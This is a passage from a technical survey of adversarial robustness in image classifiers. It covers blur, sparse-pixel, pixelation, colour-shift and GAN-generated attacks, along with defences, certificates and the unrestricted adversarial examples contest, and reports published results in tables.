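The researchers tested ABBA in AirSim, a simulator with realistic cameras, using a neighbourhood with 70 cars. For each car, they computed a harmful movement, drove the simulated camera along it in a straight line, and averaged the pictures taken on the way. The averaged pictures fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time, but three other networks only 9.7% to 14.6% of the time. The unrestricted digital version fooled Inception-v3 97.6% of the time and the others 82.9% to 90.2%, so most of ABBA's ability to fool the other networks in this test depended on freedom that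 a real camera lacks. A few trials with a hand-moved mobile phone also produced blurred photographs that Inception-v3 mislabelled.

Sound can blur a camera's picture because the motion sensor in its image stabiliser resonates at certain frequencies. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) models such an attack on systems that follow several objects through a video. With a resonance of about 26 kHz and 30 frames per second, the image oscillates some 866 times during one exposure. It spends most of that time near the two turning points, so the blur kernel has its largest weights at the ends, unlike a Gaussian kernel, which peaks in the middle. Sharp edges tend to look doubled. The model approximates the blur by averaging ten shifted copies of each frame. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to choose the settings.

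*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests cruder blurs on driving systems that combine a camera with radar. Three are standard filters that imitate dust or dirt on the lens, and four are vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blurs. The attacker needs no access to the model and controls only the strength and similar settings of each blur. These blurs are closer to the effects of bad weather or a worn camera than to ABBA, which searches for the most harmful blur for each picture.

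### Noise training and random damage

Most blur in photographs is not caused by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 to measure how well networks classify images with ordinary damage. It applies 19 kinds of random corruption, such as motion blur, fog, sensor noise and loss of contrast, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The scores measure average rather than worst-case performance, because the corruptions are not chosen to fool the network.

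In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) start from an earlier finding that adversarial training on noise improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under every type of noise and many types of blur, but reduces it under fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.66% with ordinary training to 55.29% with adversarial training.

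Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow ones that brighten a whole side of the picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Blur mainly weakens the fast waves. A three-pixel average turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into values that alternate between 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves a third of the contrast. The same average does not change the inside of a slow ramp such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3. Fog and low contrast mainly change the slow waves. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of fast waves than a natural photograph, which consists mostly of slow ones.

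Ordinary networks use high-frequency content (fine detail) even when people can hardly see it. An ImageNet network given only this content still classified more than 50% of the images correctly. According to Yin and colleagues, training with noise makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. Its accuracy then drops little when blur removes the high frequencies, but more when fog disturbs the low ones.

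Several experiments support this account. Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns of equal L2 size to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the slowest waves. Adversarial training and training on random noise each made networks much more resistant to fast waves and slightly less resistant to the slowest ones. When the added noise contained only the slowest waves, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained in these two ways. Filtering out fast waves before pictures reached the network improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast, much as adversarial training does.

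But frequency is not the whole explanation, as Yin and colleagues themselves show. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to slow waves but did worse on actual fog at every severity. Its accuracy dropped from 96.06% to 90.90% in the lightest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% in the heaviest.

Strong noise training worsens performance on ImageNet-C as a whole. Kaufmann and colleagues report an average corruption error (lower is better) of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 85.1 after L∞ training at 8/255 and 89.0 after L2 training. Part of this increase reflects worse performance on all pictures, since the L∞ training also reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5%.

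### Training on blurred pictures

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks fine-tuned on Gaussian-blurred pictures got better at classifying new blurred pictures, and stronger training blur helped more. Their accuracy on noisy pictures hardly changed, and fine-tuning on noise had almost no effect on accuracy for blurred pictures. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, in which noise training helped with many blurs, but those networks were of a different type and learned from noise throughout training. Despite the paper's title, the experiment used random corruptions rather than adversarial ones.

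Guo and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet-v2 once on 1.1 million clean ImageNet pictures and once on 1.3 million pictures, 0.2 million of which had blur chosen by the ABBA attack. The error on the motion-blurred part of ImageNet-C fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. This is a large gain, but the comparison doesn't include a network trained on ordinary motion blur, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using an attack to choose the blur. The test also used random blur, so it doesn't measure resistance to ABBA itself.

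Wang, Guo and Zuo (2021), in *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game*, compared searched blur with ordinary blur when training detectors that judge whether a picture of a face is real or fake. A detector can be about 98% accurate on fakes made with a method it has seen but fail on fakes made with a new one. One reason is that each method leaves fine traces that are easy to spot but specific to that method. Blurring these traces away during training should force the detector to look for something more general.

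Their method, blurring adversarial training, gives every pixel its own Gaussian width σ. In the one-step version, the map of widths starts at 1 everywhere and changes once:

new σ = old σ + ε · gradient of the loss with respect to σ.

The step resembles the fast gradient sign method but uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, so the blur changes most where doing so most increases the detector's loss. The detector then learns from the blurred picture with its correct label.

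In a second version, a separate network called a generator produces the map of widths from each picture. The generator is trained to raise the detector's loss on blurred pictures, while the detector is trained to lower its loss on both blurred and original ones. A single generator would have to distinguish real faces from fake ones before it could make each look like the other kind, so Wang and colleagues also tried two generators, one for real pictures and one for fakes.

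The measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher fake score than a random real picture. Guessing gives 50%. All the detectors in the table learned from fakes made by a single method, NeuralTextures. Celeb-DF is a separate collection of deepfake videos. The last column is for detectors trained on uncompressed video and tested on compressed video.

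| Addition to ordinary training | Same forgery method | Celeb-DF | Compressed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary Gaussian blur | 98.8% | 58.4% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary JPEG compression | 98.6% | 58.2% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial noise, one step | 98.0% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial blur, one step | 98.4% | 63.1% | 92.9% |
| Adversarial blur, two generators | 98.7% | 66.8% | 95.9% |

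On Celeb-DF, ordinary blur added less than one point, while blur chosen by a search with two generators added more than nine, so the search clearly mattered. One step of adversarial noise gave half of that gain, so blur itself mattered less than one might expect. On compressed video, however, adversarial noise gave no gain, and plain JPEG compression came within a point of the two generators, so choosing the right kind of damage was nearly enough.

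A detector with an AUC of 66.8% is still weak. For FaceSwap, another forgery method absent from training, the two generators raised the score from 43.6% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. More varied training data helped on Celeb-DF, where the score rose from 56.9% to 72.7% with fakes from four methods and three levels of video quality.

These experiments test detectors on unseen forgeries and changes in video quality, not on pictures an attacker has blurred to escape detection. Wang and colleagues did test their blur as an attack, but on ordinary ImageNet networks. One step of the attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 77.21% to 21.48%, slightly more than the fast gradient sign method did with noise of 16/255. Two other networks still classified about 71% of the same blurred pictures correctly. It is still unknown whether the blur-trained detectors would withstand such an attack.

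The kind of blur can also make a large difference. *AdvBlur* (2025) trains networks on blurred retinal photographs to grade diabetic eye disease in images from unfamiliar cameras and clinics. With median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the networks averaged 68.71% accuracy on three outside datasets, compared with about 57% each for Gaussian, box and bilateral blur. As with the deepfake detectors, the aim was to generalise to new data, so the result does not establish robustness to an attack.

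### Defences that add or remove blur

Some defences blur the picture before classifying it. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, took the idea from human vision, which is sharp only near the point where a person is looking. Their method, R-Blur, picks a focus point and adds random noise to the picture. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy, blurs both more strongly with distance from the focus point, and mixes them so that the colours fade towards the edges. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur's σ reaches about 11 pixels in the outer parts.

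The network trains on such pictures with randomly placed points and never sees an attack. During testing, a model that predicts human gaze selects five points in turn. Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with ordinary training and with fast adversarial training against small L∞ noise, about 2/255, on ImageNet:

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | R-Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 70.3% | 61.3% | 60.5% |
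| Random corruptions | 33.6% | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| White-box noise attacks | 0.1% | 43.5% | 17.2% |

R-Blur did best under random corruption, even though Shah and Raj left out Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise because they resemble its own processing. Against noise attacks, it was far more accurate than ordinary training but less than half as accurate as adversarial training. An attacker can compute gradients through the blurring and fading because both are differentiable, so the remaining robustness is less likely to come from hidden gradients.

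Shah and Raj removed one component at a time and found that the added noise contributed most to robustness, followed by the blur that varies with distance. Blurring the whole image evenly with σ = 10.5 improved robustness very slightly and reduced clean accuracy.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) makes a uniform blur more useful by dithering the image first, which reduces each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. A Gaussian blur then smooths the resulting speckle and what is left of the attack. With three levels, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence lowered classification accuracy by only 2.2 points, to 77.33%. That is encouraging, but one such attack is a limited test, as Athalye and colleagues showed by breaking other defences. The attack also used noise, which blur counteracts.

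A defender may try to undo a blur attack by deblurring the image. Guo and colleagues ran ABBA pictures through DeblurGANv2, a network that sharpens blurred photographs, and the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 65.3% to 31.4%. Retraining the network on ABBA pictures lowered the rate to 22.9%, but made the network worse at removing motion blur with equal weights, whose success rate as an attack rose from 15.2% to 26.4%. None of these attacks took the deblurring into account.

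*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats deblurring as a search for the most plausible explanation of the picture. Many earlier defences use a diffusion model to replace a suspicious picture with a similar but more natural one. This works for faint noise because the original has similar pixel values. But a blurred picture can be so far from its sharp original in pixel values that pictures of other classes are just as close, and the repair may produce a picture of the wrong class.

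NAPPure searches for a sharp picture and a blur kernel together. It scores each pair on how natural the picture is according to the diffusion model, how little the kernel changes the picture, and how closely the two together reproduce the input image. For example, a sharp edge blurred by a three-pixel average exactly reproduces the row 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. The search starts from the input image with no blur and adjusts the picture and the kernel in turn by gradient descent. The classifier then receives only the sharp picture.

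The same method also works against patches that cover part of a picture and distortions that shift its pixels. Nan and colleagues attacked images from GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, with patches, distortions and a blur whose kernel the attack optimised. Average accuracy was 70.8% with NAPPure, 43.2% with an earlier diffusion defence and 33.8% with standard adversarial training. But NAPPure has to be told in advance which kind of change the attacker made, and a real attacker has no reason to reveal it.

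## Large changes to a few pixels, pixelation and colour shifts

An L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out blur and many other changes that leave a picture easy to recognise. Turning one pixel white, coarsening the picture into blocks and making a red car green all change some pixel values by much more than that. Attackers who use such changes work under other limits, such as a maximum number of changed pixels or a rule that the whole picture must change colour in the same way.

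### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker replace a single pixel with any colour. The attacker sees only the class probabilities, so there is no gradient to follow. Su and colleagues search with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 new ones per round with the formula

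new candidate = a + 0.5 · (b − c),

where a, b and c are three different candidates picked at random. For example, if a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 0), b = (14, 20, 150, 90, 30) and c = (8, 16, 50, 10, 30), the new candidate is (13, 14, 250, 80, 0), an orange-red pixel at position (13, 14). Each new candidate competes with one old candidate, and the one that brings the network closer to the wrong label survives. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

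Altering one pixel changed the label of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures for three standard networks. The paper also reports rates of 63.5% to 72.9% on a version of the test set that includes blurred, rotated and noisy pictures, but the networks already misclassified some of these. On 150 ImageNet pictures, the attack succeeded against AlexNet 16.0% of the time.

These results are hard to explain as many small changes adding up. In the linear example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, noise of 8/255 could shift the score by 0.96, but one pixel can shift it by at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. A one-pixel attack can only work where the network reacts unusually strongly to a particular spot. Su and colleagues therefore suggest that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that small changes accumulate, may not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive.

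The number of changed pixels also serves as a measure of how visible the attack is. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, so changing it leaves little doubt about the correct label, although a bright dot on a dark background is easy to see.

### Searching for the worst 20 pixels

When an attack changes more pixels, the main difficulty is choosing which ones. There are about 5 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, even before choosing their colours.

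PGD works poorly under an L0 limit because the set of permitted changes is not convex, meaning that the average of two permitted changes may not be permitted. If the limit is one pixel, an attack can change either the top left pixel or the bottom right one, but the average of these two changes alters both pixels and breaks the limit. Under an L∞ limit, the average of two permitted changes is always permitted, so PGD can move gradually from one to the other. Under an L0 limit, the projection step keeps the largest changes and erases the rest. A promising new pixel starts with a small change, which the projection usually erases before it can grow, so the search gets stuck on its first choice of pixels.

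Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, avoid this by storing the choice of pixels separately from their colour changes. With a limit of 20 pixels, the attack works as follows:

1. Give every pixel a random colour change and a random score.
2. Apply the colour changes of the 20 pixels with the highest scores, and leave all other pixels as they were.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss. Adjust the colour changes by its sign, as in ordinary PGD, but allow any final value between 0 and 1.
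4. Adjust the scores by gradient ascent too, treating the selection as if it were gradual.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the selection stays the same for three rounds and the attack still fails, draw new random scores.

A pixel outside the selection can thus gain score whenever its stored colour change looks likely to raise the loss, without first having to survive as a small change. Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time in an attack on a network trained against L1 noise. The older search left the network with 49.4% accuracy. Gradual scores lowered this to 33.9%, and then adding the random restarts lowered it to 18.1%.

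For evaluation, they combine two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, and call the result Sparse-AutoAttack. As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. The table shows Sparse-AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10, and each range covers several published networks. A changed pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change.

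| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 10 pixels changed | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise, limit 8/255 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 noise, limit 0.5 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 noise, limit 12 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, plain | 84.5–86.4% | 57.4% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% |

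L∞ training helps somewhat against ten changed pixels but very little against twenty. It teaches a network to keep its label when every value moves by up to 8/255, but does not prepare it for a value that moves by 1, 32 times as far. Turning 20 pixels from black to white is a change about 15 times the L2 training limit and 5 times the L1 limit. Networks tend to be more robust when the change exceeds their training limit by a smaller factor. L1 is also the closest to L0 among the norms with a convex set, and attacks under an L1 limit tend to concentrate on relatively few pixels.

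### Training against sparse changes

The last two rows of the table come from adversarial training with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD. The TRADES version lowered clean accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with up to 200 changed pixels, plain Sparse-PGD training raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 61.2%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.0% with ordinary training to 86.2%.

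Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the training attack. When Zhong and Liu trained a TRADES network with the older search instead, it kept 61.1% accuracy under that search but 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Letting the training attack change more pixels than the test attack also helped. Training with the test limit of 20 pixels gave 34.0% robust accuracy, and training with six times as many gave 61.7%. With ten times as many, accuracy fell back to 55.5%.

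Even the better figures may overstate robustness. The plainly trained network kept about 75% accuracy under each version of Sparse-PGD used alone, but 36.2% under Sparse-RS, which suggests that its gradients were misleading. Sparse-RS was still finding new errors when its budget of 10,000 tries ran out, so a longer search would probably lower the scores further.

Training against scattered pixel changes only partly protected networks against changes to a block of pixels. When the attacker could replace one 5 × 5 patch, the TRADES network trained on scattered pixels kept 26.7% accuracy, and one trained on such patches kept 55.9%. A patch has 25 pixels, about as many as the scattered attack changes, so most of the difference comes from their arrangement. Patches are the more realistic threat to a road sign, because an attacker would use a sticker.

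These attacks do not limit how much a chosen pixel may change, and Zhong and Liu acknowledge that people can still see the altered pixels. The argument that the label stays the same is again that only a few pixels change. Twenty pixels cover 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and 200 cover 0.4% of the larger pictures.

This training is slow because it uses twenty attack steps per weight update, but cutting them to one causes catastrophic overfitting. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), plain one-step training ended with 0.0% robust accuracy. The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, so changing them by a different amount did not help the attack. When Zhong and colleagues scaled the changes down to various fractions of their full size, accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Teymourian and colleagues found a different cause for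 L∞ noise, where a shorter step in the same direction often fooled the collapsed network. Adapting the step size therefore isn't enough to prevent the collapse seen with sparse attacks.

Sparse training is also unstable because the worst set of pixels can change completely after a tiny weight update. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound on how much the training gradient g can differ between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

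‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B.

The first term approaches zero as the two sets of weights get closer, but B doesn't. B grows with the distance between the worst changes for each set of weights. Under an L0 limit, these changes may have no pixel in common, so the distance can be very large. This is only an upper bound, but measurements were consistent with it. Even with a limit of one pixel, the training loss was more rugged than under typical L1, L2 and L∞ limits.

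Their remedy smooths the loss by mixing the losses on clean and attacked pictures, replacing the hard labels with softer ones based on the network's own predictions, and adding random noise to the training pictures. With these changes, one-step training reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 50 minutes, compared with 61.7% in five and a half hours for the original 20-step TRADES version. But the faster method was less accurate on clean pictures, at 82.5% compared with 89.8%.

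### Pixelation

Pixelation changes many more values than a sparse attack, but gives the attacker little control over each one. The Pixel attack by Kaufmann and colleagues, one of the eight main attacks in ImageNet-UA, makes a picture look lower in resolution. It divides the picture into square blocks, computes the average colour of each, and uses an adjustable number for each block to set how strongly that block is pixelated.

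If this number is a share s between 0 and 1, the attack mixes each old value with the block average, as the Blur attack mixes sharp and blurred values. For example, a block across a sharp edge might have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.5. With s = 0.3, the four values become 0.15, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.85. Each has moved by 0.15, nearly five times the 8/255 limit, but the edge is still clear. With s = 1, all four values become 0.5 and the edge disappears.

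PGD searches for the most harmful pixelation strength in every block at once, so it may coarsen an animal's head and leave the grass sharp. The random version of pixelation in ImageNet-C applies the same strength everywhere. Kaufmann and colleagues report that their attacks do only moderate damage before the search, much like the random corruptions in ImageNet-C, and far more after it.

The limit applies to the block strengths rather than to the difference in pixel values. The benchmark uses three levels. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study at the middle one to check that the pictures kept their meaning. At that level, a standard ResNet-50 classified 0.3% of the pixelated pictures correctly, and one trained on L∞ noise of 8/255 classified 5.2% correctly.

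### Shifting every colour at once

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) start from the observation that people recognise objects mainly by shape, so a blue frog still looks like a frog. They describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue components. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is how colourful the pixel is, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue components. The attack adds the same number to every pixel's hue and a second number to every pixel's saturation, and leaves value unchanged.

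A colour shift can change pixel values enormously. Moving the hue of a pure red pixel a third of the way around the colour wheel turns it from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), which is pure green. But the attacker controls only two numbers for the whole picture, and outlines mostly survive because the same shift applies to every pixel.

With so few choices, random search is enough. The attack tries up to 1,000 shifts per picture. It can shift the hue by any amount, but it keeps changes in saturation small at first because very grey or very garish pictures look less natural. On the first try, which changed only the hue, more than 14% of the CIFAR-10 pictures fooled an ordinary network.

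| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on L∞ noise | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on colour-shifted pictures | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Noise training gave almost no protection. Training on colour shifts protected the network much better, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. The training shifts were random, not chosen to fool the network. Two numbers define each shift, and random sampling covers their range fairly well, though it would cover the 3,072 numbers of norm-bounded noise very poorly. Hosseini and Poovendran did not test the colour-trained network against other attacks, but they expected it to remain vulnerable to other changes that keep a picture's meaning.

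Their evidence that the images kept their meaning is a set of sample pictures and the argument about shape. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes are vehicles and animals. It would be weaker for classes that differ in colour, since a lemon turned green looks a lot like a lime.

### Recolouring functions and sensitive regions

A hue shift is a simple case of a recolouring function, a rule that assigns a new colour to each old one. ReColorAdv, an attack published by Laidlaw and Feizi in 2019, searches over a much larger family of these functions, so it can, for example, turn reds slightly orange and leave blues unchanged. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), ReColorAdv works in CIELUV, a colour space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people more closely than it does in red, green and blue values.

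ReColorAdv applies the same function to every pixel's colour, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. If a car and the sky behind it are exactly the same blue, the attack can't recolour one without the other. It also can't put a speckled pattern on a plain wall, as norm-bounded noise can. Because the function is smooth, similar colours stay similar, so a gentle gradient in the sky doesn't break into bands.

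ReColorAdv and the hue shift both ignore what the picture shows, so they may turn a face green. ColorFool, a 2020 attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, addresses this by using automatic segmentation to find the regions where people are sensitive to colour, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021). The attack then concentrates its changes elsewhere, such as on a painted wall, which could plausibly be many colours. Shamsabadi and colleagues checked the results with automatic quality scores, which Fazlija and colleagues consider a poor guide to human perception.

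### Plausible colours and borrowed textures

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, rely on a neural network trained to colour black-and-white pictures to produce plausible colours. Their colour attack converts a photograph to greyscale and gives it to this network along with hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions by gradient descent until the classifier outputs a particular wrong label.

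To keep important colours realistic, the attack divides the picture into eight groups of similar colours and measures how certain the colouring network is about each group. Roads are nearly always grey, for example, but umbrellas come in many colours. The attack starts with 50 hints showing the true colours, taken from the groups where the network is most certain. Using more groups gives more natural colours but a weaker attack.

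Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the weights of the colouring network, which removes this restraint. The attack tinted a whole picture green, like the grass around most golf carts, to make the classifier label it "golf cart". It made the road blue in a picture of a car to get the label "tench", a kind of fish. The classifier had evidently learned to associate these colours with the classes.

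A second attack finds a picture of the target class that resembles the original, then alters the original so that its texture statistics, measured inside another network, move towards those of the target-class picture. A weight sets how strongly the texture changes, and the attack stops after a few steps. Neither attack limits the pixel difference. The largest change to any value averaged 0.45 for the standard colour attack and 0.20 for the lightest texture attack, about 14 and 6 times the 8/255 limit.

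Both attacks, given full access to an ordinary ResNet-50, made it produce the chosen wrong label at least 97.9% of the time. Bhattad and colleagues then tested the same pictures on two larger networks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded and how often people picked the altered picture as the more realistic of a pair.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarially trained | Chosen as more realistic |
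|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise (two methods) | 1.1% | 1.4% | about 50% |
| Colour, hints from one group | 12.1% | 11.6% | 42.7% |
| Colour, hints from four groups | 14.1% | 12.5% | 47.3% |
| Texture, light | 10.9% | 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Texture, strong | 22.3% | 6.9% | 40.6% |

Adversarial training cut the success of the texture attacks by about 70% to 80%, but made little difference to the colour attacks. The texture changes are mostly fine detail, while the colour changes are smooth and follow the outlines of objects. Yin and colleagues' frequency account would predict this difference if the network was trained on noise, as is usual. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that their colour attack also works because it changes colour without changing brightness. The two usually change together in natural pictures, so the classifier may rarely have seen colour change alone.

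As with ABBA, these are transfer results, and an attack computed directly on the larger networks would probably succeed more often.

In the user study, 598 online workers saw pairs of pictures, an original and its altered version, for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. If people could not tell them apart, they would choose the altered picture half the time. They chose pictures altered by the standard colour attack nearly that often, 47.3% of the time. When Bhattad and colleagues enlarged ordinary noise until its biggest change averaged 0.35, people chose the noisy pictures only 33.2% of the time, although the colour attack's biggest changes were even larger. The L∞ norm, which measures the biggest change, is therefore a poor measure of how strange a picture looks.

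A score near 50% still doesn't prove that people can't see the difference. Fazlija and colleagues argue that researchers making this claim must decide in advance how far from 50% the score may be, then test enough people to show that it falls within that range. They found no earlier study that met their standard. They also screen participants for colour blindness, since people who can't see the altered colours would make a colour attack seem harder to notice than it is.

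Bhattad and colleagues' workers also did not say what the pictures showed. A picture can look realistic but no longer match its original label. This is a particular concern for the texture attack, which deliberately borrows texture from the wrong class.

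## Adversarial images made by generative models

Blur, recolouring and pixel attacks all start from a photograph that someone has already labelled. An attacker with a generative model can instead make a new picture, such as a handwritten 7. The attack succeeds if people see a 7 but the classifier labels it as something else. Because the picture is new, only people can confirm its correct label.

### Searching a generator's latent code

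Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. In the version they used, AC-GAN, the generator also receives a class label, and an auxiliary classifier checks whether the picture matches that label. Each latent code gives a different picture of the requested class.

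The attack leaves the generator alone and adjusts the latent code z by gradient descent to lower

−log f(wrong label) + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(correct label).

Here f is the probability that the target classifier assigns to a chosen wrong label, and the first term falls as f rises. The middle term compares each number in z with its random starting value in z⁰. With ε = 0.1, moving a number from 0.50 to 0.58 incurs no penalty, while moving it to 0.75 incurs a penalty of 0.15. Without this term, the search might end at the same picture every time. In the last term, c is the probability that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the correct label. This classifier replaces a human judge, and the term keeps the picture recognisable. A variant of the attack also adds a small amount of norm-bounded noise to the generated picture.

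Because the auxiliary classifier can be wrong, Song and colleagues had five online workers label each picture and used the majority answer. Workers could also answer that a picture belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority answer was right 99.6% of the time. The researchers chose tasks on which people were unlikely to disagree: classifying MNIST digits, photographed digits from SVHN, and CelebA faces as female or male. The table shows their results against adversarially trained networks.

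| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success of noise attacks | Success of generated pictures | Generated pictures plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The success rates for noise and for generated pictures measure different things. For noise, the rate is the share of test pictures that an attack could make the network mislabel. For generated pictures, all of which had already fooled the network, it is the share that people labelled as intended. So 85.2% means that most of the failures found by the search were genuine digits, not that the network fails on most new digits.

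Song and colleagues tested other networks on the valid digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network. The same type of network with ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly, and a different adversarially trained network classified 93.7% correctly. The search had therefore mainly found weaknesses of one particular network, rather than digits that were simply hard to read. Adding noise of up to 0.3 to the generated digits lowered these two accuracies to 78.3% and 84.9%.

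Song and colleagues explain the attack with the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made about pixels, but here the small changes add up across the numbers in the latent code. Their explanation is idealised because it also assumes that the generator never produces an image of the wrong class.

### Why the certificates still hold

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no noise within a stated limit can change the network's label for a particular image. Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST networks. L∞ noise of up to 0.1 was proven to cause errors on at most 5.8% of the digit images for the stronger network and 35.0% for the weaker one. The attack produced 1,000 misclassified pictures per digit for each network, and people confirmed the intended label for 88.8% of those made against the stronger network and 86.6% of those made against the weaker one.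 The rates were lowest for the digit 1, at 57.3% and 48.3%.

This is consistent with the certificates, because each one covers only the images within 0.1 of a particular digit. Moving a stroke by a single pixel is enough to exceed that limit, so a newly drawn digit can easily lie outside the range of every certificate. Because the network already mislabels the generated image, certifying that image would guarantee only that nearby images get the same wrong label.

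Certificates for other norms have the same limitation. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a network with certified protection against L2 noise. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean pictures but 21.7% or 37.8% on generated ones, depending on which of the generator's inputs the attack changed.

An attacker can also defeat a certified network with more noise than it is certified to resist, but such noise is easier to see. Song and colleagues increased the noise until it succeeded about as often as their own attack, then showed people pairs of real and synthetic images and asked them to pick the synthetic one. For attacks on the weaker certified network, people identified the noisy digits 92.9% of the time and the generated ones 76.8% of the time. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot than the noisy ones,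 though people still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

### A contest that allowed any picture

If an attacker can use any image, every mistake a network makes is a successful attack, so a network that must always answer is robust only if it never errs. Brown and colleagues therefore let models abstain in their bird-or-bicycle contest and required only that they make no confident mistakes.

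To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required each one to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, with no mistakes among those it classified. It could abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures. Attackers received the model's code and weights. At least three people judged each submitted picture, and all of them had to be certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

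Making no confident mistakes is a much stricter standard than robust accuracy. The network that holds the CIFAR-10 record resists an attack on 75% of the test images, but it would lose this contest immediately unless it abstained on the rest.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixel values and one that rotates and shifts the picture. They wrote a defence to show how a model could pass parts of the warm-up without being robust. It added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the boundary between the classes, which defeated the pixel attack that follows that boundary. The rounding removed the gradients that the other pixel attack tries to estimate. Athalye and colleagues had found such hidden gradients in published defences.

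The pictures, evaluation code and warm-up attacks were ready at the launch, according to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The project page of Brown and colleagues lists a baseline network from October 2018 that scored 98.8% in its best test and 2.5% in its worst, even though it could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. The main contest was to begin once somebody had conclusively solved the warm-up, but it apparently never opened. The project's code was last changed in September 2020.

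### Attacks with diffusion models

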